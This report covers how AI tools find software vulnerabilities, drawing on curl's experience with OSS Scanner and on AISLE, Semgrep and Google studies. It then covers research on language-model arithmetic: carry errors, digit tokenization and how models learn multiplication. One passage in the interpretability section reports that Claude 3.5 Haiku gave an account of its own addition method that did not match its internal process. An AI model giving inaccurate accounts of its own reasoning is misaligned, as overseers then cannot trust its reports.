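OSS Scanner runs on Anthropic's computers, searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities, and sends the results to their maintainers. curl enrolled at the end of October and on 5 November received an automated email with 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team had not yet examined when Stenberg published the results.

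The maintainers accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities and lowered the severity of the one rated medium to low. They judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

| Scan of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Accepted | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
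|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Five reports are too few to say much about a rate, so the fall from 20% to 11% means little. In the larger November batch, something was wrong with the code in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but the maintainers mostly disagreed that the problem threatened security. About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, roughly half the share in the OSS Scanner batch. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

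Part of that gap comes from a change in curl's rules. The project had recently adopted stricter criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, and it now classes far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs more often. Some of the 36 might have passed in the spring. Curl therefore judged OSS Scanner's reports by somewhat different standards than the earlier ones, and the totals don't show how much of the gap this explains.

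Even when a report is correct, maintainers still have to fix the bug. Many of the 45 reports came with a proposed fix, but someone usually had to read through a very long text and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. No user had ever run into most of the bugs. Given how trivial the findings were, Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later batches looked the same.

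### Why a crash is easier to check than a vulnerability

A tool such as AddressSanitizer can report a crash without information about what the software is for. Anyone can rerun the same input and get the same result.

A crash is a vulnerability only if someone untrustworthy can cause it and gain something by doing so, and the software was meant to prevent it. For example, a library might crash when it receives an impossible setting. If only the developer who builds the library into an app can choose that setting, no attacker gains anything, and the developer will notice the crash and correct the mistake. But if a website can choose the setting, the same faulty line, with the same error message, may let a stranger disable the app.

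The disputes over curl reports were about questions of this sort. The three false positives in May concerned behaviour that the documentation had warned developers about. Many other recent reports describe strange sequences of options that do cause something unexpected, but that nobody is likely to use in a real application. The project can't dismiss every minor case, because if it refuses a CVE number for a true vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body can assign one.

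Stenberg notes that people, too, find this line hard to draw. AI reports have otherwise improved a great deal. curl used to receive many that were invented, but these have almost disappeared since spring 2026, and reports now often include a test that reproduces the problem. In the past few months the project has received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all involving AI in some way.

Most of the vulnerabilities that curl confirms are not the kind that memory checkers detect. Only 14 of the 81 from 2026 (17%) came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. So people using AI are also finding real flaws that have no easy automatic check and that a maintainer has to check instead. The volume of this work has brought curl's main developers close to their limit. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly in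 the hope that others will help assess them, even though this gives attackers a little more time to use the flaws.

### Recognising a flaw in a selected passage

Within two days of the Mythos announcement in April, AISLE published a test meant to show that much smaller models could do similar work. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with models from several developers. Fort concluded that the system matters more than the model, and AISLE benefits if customers believe this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes this conflict of interest and adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier, who cited the test when calling Mythos "marketing hype", is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

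Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had described and cut out the function (a named section of a program that does one job) containing each one. Fort then gave the code to eight small or cheap models, with some explanation of its context, and asked them to assess its security in a single reply without tools. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, a fairly simple case in which the program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

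The models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. The question had told the models which kind of arithmetic to think about. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on how well these models would do searching a whole program without hints.

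A reader soon pointed out another weakness in the test. Every function in it was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have got a perfect score. Fort then gave six of the models both the original FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged both versions correctly every time.

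False alarms matter far more in a whole program, where most functions are sound. Let p be the share of functions that contain a vulnerability, d the share of those that a model detects, and f the share of sound functions that it wrongly reports. The confirmation rate c is then:

c = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In an imaginary program with 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, a model that detects all ten but wrongly reports 10% of the others would produce ten correct reports and 999 false ones, a confirmation rate of about 1%. To raise that rate to half, the model could wrongly report only one in a thousand of the sound functions. In Fort's original test p was 1, so the formula gives a confirmation rate of 100% however often the model raises false alarms.

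Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests how well models find flaws when they have to look through more code. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave models either the whole file containing one of the same two flaws or just the relevant function, and ran each test eight times. The table combines the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 24 runs in each case.

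| Flaw | Right flaw as main finding, whole file | Right flaw as main finding, function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24, usually only partly explained |

Starting from a single file still makes the task easier, since an operating system has thousands. On the other hand, the prompts were simple, and better ones may help a lot. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file. Both models only partly identified the FFmpeg flaw.

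AISLE then tried a whole program. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, asks it for vulnerabilities, and has the same kind of model sceptically review the answers several times. For the known FreeBSD flaw, now tested within its full 1,653-line file, the review greatly reduced false alarms. Three models took part in both of AISLE's tests, with three runs each. They correctly cleared the repaired code in eight of nine runs, up from five, but detected the original flaw in only six of nine, down from all nine, because the review had also removed some true reports.

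The scanner went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs, some of which the maintainers had confirmed by the time of the post. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees. This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large program. It doesn't give a confirmation rate, because nobody checked most of the candidates. Fort also expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier with its full system.

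### Google's analysis of flaws found by AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, has the fullest figures for software in general. The group examined vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 and evidence of which ones attackers had used. The number of CVEs disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

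Google compared vulnerabilities that it considered "likely AI-discovered" with the rest. Half of the AI group allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run commands on somebody else's machine from a distance. The share in the other group was 26% (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google also rated each flaw's risk on its own scale, which differs from the industry's standard severity scores. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the full breakdown.

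| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

The AI group contains far fewer low-risk flaws, but its share of flaws in the highest-risk category differs by only one percentage point. Google's researchers attribute much of this pattern to the choice of targets. Research teams direct AI agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect privileged parts of a system, where any flaw is likely to be serious. Human experts examining the same targets would probably also find fewer low-risk flaws. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the target, Google would need to compare flaws found by people and by AI in the same software.

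The labels are uncertain. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's warning that CVE records have no standard way to mark a discovery by AI, so the comparison group must include some AI finds. Companies that run online services often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number. If finders are more likely to mention AI when the discovery is impressive, the labelled group will also make AI finds look more serious than they are.

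Some AI discoveries did matter. An agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. Most vulnerabilities are never attacked, whoever finds them. Google saw attacks on about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), published in July, reported a similarly small share for those found by AI. A low rate of attacks doesn't make the reports wrong, since the point of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone uses them.

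### What the yearly totals can show

Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that organisations had published more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 for the whole year. The total had already passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the figure for 2025.

AI very probably accounts for part of this rise, but the totals can't show how much. Disclosures were already growing fast before models became good at finding flaws, with submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rising by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Changes in counting also add to the numbers. Some open-source projects now assign CVEs automatically, and Antipov reports that about 5,000 of the CVEs from January to August mention the Linux kernel, which is roughly one in twelve. Mozilla's switch to a separate advisory for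 each bug has a similar effect. There is also more software to find flaws in, including AI software, which accounted for over 1,500 of the year's vulnerabilities by August.

The number of serious flaws has also grown. Google rated 131 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in January as high risk, and 350 of those disclosed in August. Their share of all disclosures rose only slightly, from 2.6% to 3.3%. Almost all of the growth was in flaws that Google rates as low or medium risk.

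Figures for single organisations come closer to showing a cause. VulnCheck's *AI-assisted vulnerability discovery* reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source programs, has published over 170% more CVEs. Apache takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and VulnCheck lists Apache flaws that researchers found with AI tools. But Anthropic also gave the foundation $1.5 million to help its maintainers cope, which could also have contributed to the increase, because maintainers with more time can process more reports from any source.

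None of these totals gives a confirmation rate, because a rejected report normally gets no CVE number. For example, OSS Scanner's 45 reports to curl will add only five to the 2026 count, although the maintainers had to assess the other 40 too.

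## Google's test of adding long numbers

curl's maintainers can spend hours deciding whether a reported bug is a vulnerability. Addition involves no such judgement, because every sum has one correct answer. In February 2026 Bie and colleagues, six researchers at Google, published a large test of how well language models add and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### The test and its results

The researchers generated 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, which makes 10,000 sums. They sent each sum to each model with the request "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They also tried other wordings, but none worked significantly better.

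The marking was mostly lenient. A program removed commas from the reply and picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If that sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. But the program rejected "1 234" because of the space, so a model that wrote its numbers this way would have lost marks unfairly.

The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download. Without running code, the accuracy of all six fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than slightly shorter ones. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed nearly all its errors, except when it didn't use the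 tool or miscopied the result.

Bie and colleagues don't report how much hidden reasoning each model could do before answering. This is a serious gap, because more thinking raised Gemini 3's accuracy on long numbers by over 20 percentage points in Ni's tests. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) partly fill it in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with thinking switched on, usually on 200 problems at each length. These models also became less accurate at addition as the numbers grew.

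All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on later models is mixed, and none of it repeats Google's test. Ni found that GPT-5.4 answered 76.6% of questions correctly on numbers of familiar length but only 40.2% on longer ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. These averages cover many number tasks, such as comparing decimals and converting fractions, so they don't measure addition alone. But *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online comparison, reports that by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake in 35 attempts. Newer models therefore probably add better than the ones Google tested, but we don't know how much better they are at 50 or 100 digits.

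### Shifted numbers and wrong carries

At school, people learn to write one number under the other and add each column, starting from the right. When a column comes to 10 or more, they carry 1 into the next column. Most of the models' wrong answers look like one of two slips in this method.

In a misalignment error, the answer matches the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. In a close carry error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong, either carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10.

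| Mistake | Sum | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second number shifted one place to the right | 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 | 5,679,006 |
| Carry from a column that adds up to 9 | 10 + 19 | 29 | 39 |
| No carry from a column that adds up to 10 | 11 + 19 | 30 | 20 |

Shifting the second number one place to the right gives the same digits as putting a zero at the end of the first, so the wrong answer in the top row is the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456.

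A column's total includes any carry from the column to its right. In 147 + 255, the example from *The Lookahead Limitation*, the tens column therefore totals 10, and an answer that starts with a 3 contains a close carry error.

Bie and colleagues used a program to classify thousands of wrong answers. It counted an answer as misaligned if the first six digits matched the sum you get when one number is shifted left or right by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time. The remaining digits didn't have to match, because models that have made one mistake tend to make more. For close carries, the program found the first wrong digit from the left and checked whether it was too high by 1 next to a column of 9, or too low by 1 next to a column of 10.

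| Model | Mistakes that fit either pattern | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, not of all its answers, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's high figure doesn't mean it made more mistakes than GPT-5. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, which usually leave the answer almost right. Most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, which can change nearly every digit.

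Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. Other mistakes fit none of the patterns the researchers defined.

The two patterns describe the wrong answers well, but they don't show that the models add column by column. A model could use a different method and still make errors that look like missed carries.

### Digits in groups of three

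Part of the misalignment problem seems to come from how some models receive numbers. The software that prepares text for GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, with any one or two leftover digits at the end. It splits 123456789 into "123", "456" and "789", which match the millions, thousands and units. But 1234567890 becomes "123", "456", "789" and "0", which no longer match the thousands and millions, because people group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567,890.

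GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was divisible by three, especially on longer numbers. Bie and colleagues checked other models for this pattern by measuring how regularly misalignment errors rose and fell with length. They found a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to receive digits in groups of three. They inferred Claude's grouping from Anthropic's token-counting service, whose count rises by one for every three digits. The two Gemini models and Gemma, which appear to receive each digit as a separate token, showed no such cycle.

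The size of the shift also suggests that tokens are involved. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the length of one full token. Except in GPT-5, the shift nearly always made the first number too large. The researchers suggest that the models picked this up from their training text, where people usually write the longer number first when they add numbers of different lengths.

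But grouping digits in threes can't be the main cause of misalignment, because the models that receive single digits made more of these errors overall. Longer tokens may help by giving a model fewer items to line up, though the leftover digits may undo some of the benefit. The models differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of how digits are grouped.

A better test changes the format of the numbers while keeping the model the same. Singh and Strouse (2024), cited by Bie and colleagues, made GPT-4 more accurate by inserting separators that forced it to group digits from the right. But separators don't always help. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a model at different stages of post-training. Placing a vertical bar between all the digits lowered the final version's accuracy from 85.9% to 56.3%,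 even though the prompt explained the notation.

The same study also tested answers written in reverse, with the units first. This order should make carrying easier, because the model can work out each carry before it needs it. Yet accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for the version trained only on example answers. A format that suits the arithmetic can still be harder for a model that has rarely seen it, so digit order alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

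### How small error rates add up

A model that handles almost every carry correctly can still get many long sums wrong. Bie and colleagues describe this with a simple probability model. Suppose that a sum contains n close carries and that the language model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance of getting one right is 1 − p, so the chance of getting them all right is:

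P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

When the digits are random, about one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers contains roughly 15. If the model made a mistake at 2% of close carries, it would get about 74% of such sums right (0.98¹⁵). To get 99% right, it could make a mistake at only about one close carry in 1,500.

The formula also predicts where the first mistake should occur. The chance of exactly i correct close carries followed by a mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The researchers tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out any in which the language model made another kind of mistake. They chose p to match each model's error rate on these sums, so the formula was bound to get the overall rate right, and only the positions of the first mistakes tested it.

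The results often matched the formula's predictions, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely than predicted to make a mistake at the last close carry. This fits their generally better accuracy on the rightmost digits, where fewer columns remain that could send a carry. The formula leaves out misalignment, so it can't predict the overall accuracy of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes are mostly misalignments.

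Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of the same type fit poorly when they applied it to every token of the answer. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up inside the model as the problem gets longer, and that a wrong digit appears once their total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of internal noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which an answer can go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to:

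a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here a is the accuracy and c is the length of the numbers. The table compares this curve with the formula for independent close carries, using p = 2% and choosing r so that both give 74% at 75 digits. The percentages are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

| Digits in each number | Independent close carries | Noise that builds up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | Almost 100% |
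| 40 | 85% | 99% |
| 75 | 74% | 74% |
| 100 | 67% | 53% |

Accuracy starts to fall immediately if errors are independent, but if noise builds up, short sums are almost always correct and accuracy then drops quickly as the sums get longer. Good results at 20 digits would therefore be a poor guide to results at 100.

The noise formula fit the addition results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but did not fit those of Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, because its errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that this model used different methods for different lengths. In a new prompt that didn't mention addition, they told the models to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow fixed steps. The formula then fit all three models. This supports their explanation, but the new prompt also made the models write out every intermediate result, and that alone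 could have made the errors more regular.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Google's formula covers only close carries in a selected set of sums, while Raju and Netrapalli tried to predict whether the whole answer would be right.

### How earlier models add small numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four language models to see whether they had learned a general method for arithmetic, like column addition, or had memorised answers. The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J.

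To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's activity with its activity from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, that part was important. In Llama3-8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, only about 1.5% of the neurons (small units whose activity depends on the input) in the middle and later layers were needed to get the right answers.

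Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule only makes some answers slightly more likely, but many of them together make 158 the most likely answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that lies between a general method and a memorised list.

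The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model didn't fail completely, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. The researchers also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems the model got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

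*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture of shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated a sum near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these led to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

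The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They found no sign that it had done this internally. They think a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a separate process. So asking a model how it reached a wrong total may not reveal what went wrong.

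Both studies explain Google's results only to a limited extent. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers and answers that fit into a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A model can add 36 and 59 using a rough estimate and the last digit, but in a 50-digit sum it has to get dozens of digits right, and each may depend on a carry.

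### Carries as rough quantities

A more recent study, *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), examined carries directly by giving Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. It found that the model's internal activity varies smoothly with a quantity called the carry potential, Φ, which measures how much the columns to the right add up to, rather than representing a carry simply as a whole number.

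In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, these are worth 1.4 and 0.11, so Φ is 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. A small error doesn't matter if the estimate is 1.51, which still rounds down to 1, but it can change the result if the estimate is close to a whole number. As this predicts, error rates in the experiment rose sharply near whole numbers and fell between them. The best fit put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05.

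This could explain why close carries cause so much trouble. Φ is between 0.9 and 1 when the next column to the right adds up to 9, and between 1 and 1.1 when it adds up to 10. These are the values closest to 1, where the carry changes. With noise of 0.05, the chance of a wrong carry would be about 16% at a Φ of 0.95, but only about 0.1% at 0.85.

The researchers also tested which part of the calculation was weaker. They trained small programs to read the column total and the carry from the model's internal activity, then used those readings to correct its digits. Supplying the true column total raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it from 86.3% to 96.0%. The model's handling of carries was therefore the main source of error. This is good evidence for one small model, but the 0.05 figure comes from sums of three numbers and may be quite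 different in the larger models that Google tested.

### Adding exact addition to a model

The basic design of language models doesn't prevent accurate addition. In November 2026, Rivadeneira Quintero gave an AI coding agent access to the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models and told it to make them add correctly (*Don't Train It, Write It*, 2026). The prompt was almost the same as Google's and asked for only the final number. Before the changes, the larger model got at most 2% of sums right at every length from 17 to 30 digits. In a small trial that let it reason in writing, it solved none of 20 sums with 20-digit numbers and usually ran out of space before giving an answer.

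The agent designed extra components, without training them on examples, and added them to the models' existing layers. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Each of the ten attempts, five on each model, produced a version that answered every test sum correctly. The test had 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits.

Ordinary training on examples worked much less well. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The model then got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30. It had improved at the lengths it was trained on but had not learned a method that worked for longer numbers.

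According to the reports on all ten versions, even the modified models may make mistakes when five to eight columns in a row add up to 9, with the exact number depending on the version. In 44,444 + 55,555, every column adds up to 9 and the answer is 99,999. If the first number is changed to 44,445, a carry from the units runs through the other four columns and the answer is 100,000. Random sums rarely contain such long runs, so a perfect score on them doesn't prove that a model can add every pair of numbers correctly.

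## Multiplying without a calculator: why it is hard to learn and how far models now get

Multiplication is harder than addition for a language model, even when the numbers are short. When you add two numbers, each digit of the answer depends on the two digits above it and a carry of 0 or 1. In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives 16 products for two four-digit numbers and 81 for two nine-digit numbers. The carries between columns can also be far larger than 1.

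### The rule for each digit of a product

Count the positions in a number from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and those of the second b₀, b₁, b₂. To find digit k of the product, first add up all the digit products whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, for all i + j = k

Then add the carry r from the previous column. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry:

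cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps only the last digit, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, 4,738 × 6,295 is 29,825,710. The table shows the working for the last four digits, ending with the thousands digit, 5.

| Column | Digit products | Sum | With the carry | Digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (k = 0) | 8×5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
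| Tens (k = 1) | 8×9 + 3×5 | 87 | 91 | 1 | 9 |
| Hundreds (k = 2) | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×5 | 78 | 87 | 7 | 8 |
| Thousands (k = 3) | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×5 | 137 | 145 | 5 | 14 |

The thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 digit products, four of them directly and six through the carry of 8. In the product of two 50-digit numbers, the corresponding digit depends on 1,275 digit products.

The first and last digits of the answer are much easier to get than the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate is usually enough for the first digit (4,700 × 6,300 is 29,610,000). A wrong answer can therefore have the right first and last digits and be about the right size, with all its mistakes in the middle.

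### Three ways to train a small model

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers from scratch on only the products of two four-digit numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The main models had two layers with four heads each, the smallest size at which the researchers got any method to work.

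The training set had 80,800 problems, with all digits written in reverse, units first, which should make carrying easier. The result still depended almost entirely on the training method.

| Training method | Whole products right |
|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | Under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Problems and answers, with running totals as an extra target | 99% |

With standard training, the first method, the model got about 81% of the individual digits right but almost never got a whole product right. Its accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the training problems, even though training continued to 60. A larger model, with 12 layers and eight attention heads in each, did just as badly.

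In the second method, the training examples at first included full written working. For 4,738 × 6,295, the working would begin with 4,738 × 5 = 23,690, then add 4,738 × 90 = 426,420 for a running total of 450,110, and continue in the same way for the 200 and the 6,000. After each pass through the problems, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. By then the model could answer all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing out any working.

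The third method gave the model a second objective and never used written working. For each digit of the answer, two of the model's attention heads had to predict the column's total including the carry, such as the 145 in the thousands column above. That total gives both the digit to write and the next carry.

### Storing and retrieving digit products

Bai and colleagues then looked inside the model that had learned from disappearing steps and found that it stored digit products early and retrieved them later. In the example, the hundreds digit needs 7×5, 3×9 and 8×2, plus the carry from the tens.

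In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time. While the model processes the 5 of 6,295, heads pick out that 5 and the 7 of 4,738. At the 2, one head picks out the 3 and the 9 while another picks out the 8 and the 2. Each head stores its pair at the token being processed. When the model writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve these pairs, along with the pairs 8 and 9 and 3 and 5, whose products the carry depends on. Each pair is stored as a weighted mix of its two digits, from which the model can compute their product.

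The model with standard training lacked this arrangement. The researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured how the probabilities of each answer digit shifted. The middle answer digits responded to all the digits they depend on in the successful model, but didn't respond properly to some of the earlier digits in the failed one. The researchers could also read the running totals much more accurately from the successful model's internal activity than from the failed model's.

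Bai and colleagues describe the failed model as stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small training step can improve, even though a very different set would do far better. Similarly, a walker in fog who only goes downhill can get stuck in a hollow before reaching the valley.

The failed model quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between, even when they were the only remaining source of error. This is probably because the middle digits need several attention heads to store and retrieve the right pairs together, so getting only one part right improves the result little. Written steps and running totals both reward the model for getting parts of the calculation right.

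The score of under 1% applies to small transformers trained only on this task. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a two-billion-parameter model trained on multiplication reached 95% and then stopped improving.

### Is the distance between digits the real problem?

Bai and colleagues attribute models' failure to learn multiplication to long-range dependencies: the model has to combine digits that are far apart in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, the digits to be combined are next to each other.

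To show this, Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers (written with only 0 and 1) in a grid. A network with 321 parameters learned a single rule for updating each cell from its neighbours, and applied it repeatedly until nothing changed. Wei trained the network on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

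The experiment shows that the layout matters a great deal, but it also makes the task easier in other ways. The grid already contains every digit product, so the network only has to add them up and carry. The network can take more steps for longer numbers, about one for each binary digit. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat that step.

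Wei also cites Qiu, Li and colleagues, who raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% without a grid. They combined several training techniques like reversing the answer or starting with short numbers before moving to longer ones. This result supports Bai and colleagues' practical point that a transformer can learn to multiply if its training guides it past the local optimum.

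### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A failed training run doesn't prove that a transformer can't do a task, because training may have missed weights that work. Theorists therefore study what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights.

A transformer puts each token through the same number of layers, whether the question is 3 × 4 or 4,738 × 6,295. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this limits which problems it can solve in a direct answer. If the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The circuit for a longer input can be wider, but it can't have more stages.

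If some widely believed conjectures about computation are true, this rules out exact answers to several kinds of problem, such as large systems of linear equations. But computer scientists have known since the 1980s that circuits of this type can multiply, and Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that correctly executes such a circuit when the input includes a description of it. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to think that transformers can't answer multiplication problems directly. It also applies only to inputs above some unspecified length, so it has no bearing on four-digit numbers.

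The experiment by Bai and colleagues is better evidence about four-digit multiplication. The same two-layer network scored under 1% with one training method and 100% with another, so the number of layers was not the obstacle.

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that small transformers and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B became much less accurate at multiplication when they stored their internal numbers less precisely, though addition still worked adequately. One plausible reason is that a carry in addition is only 0 or 1, while a product can require a running total such as 145 to be exactly right.

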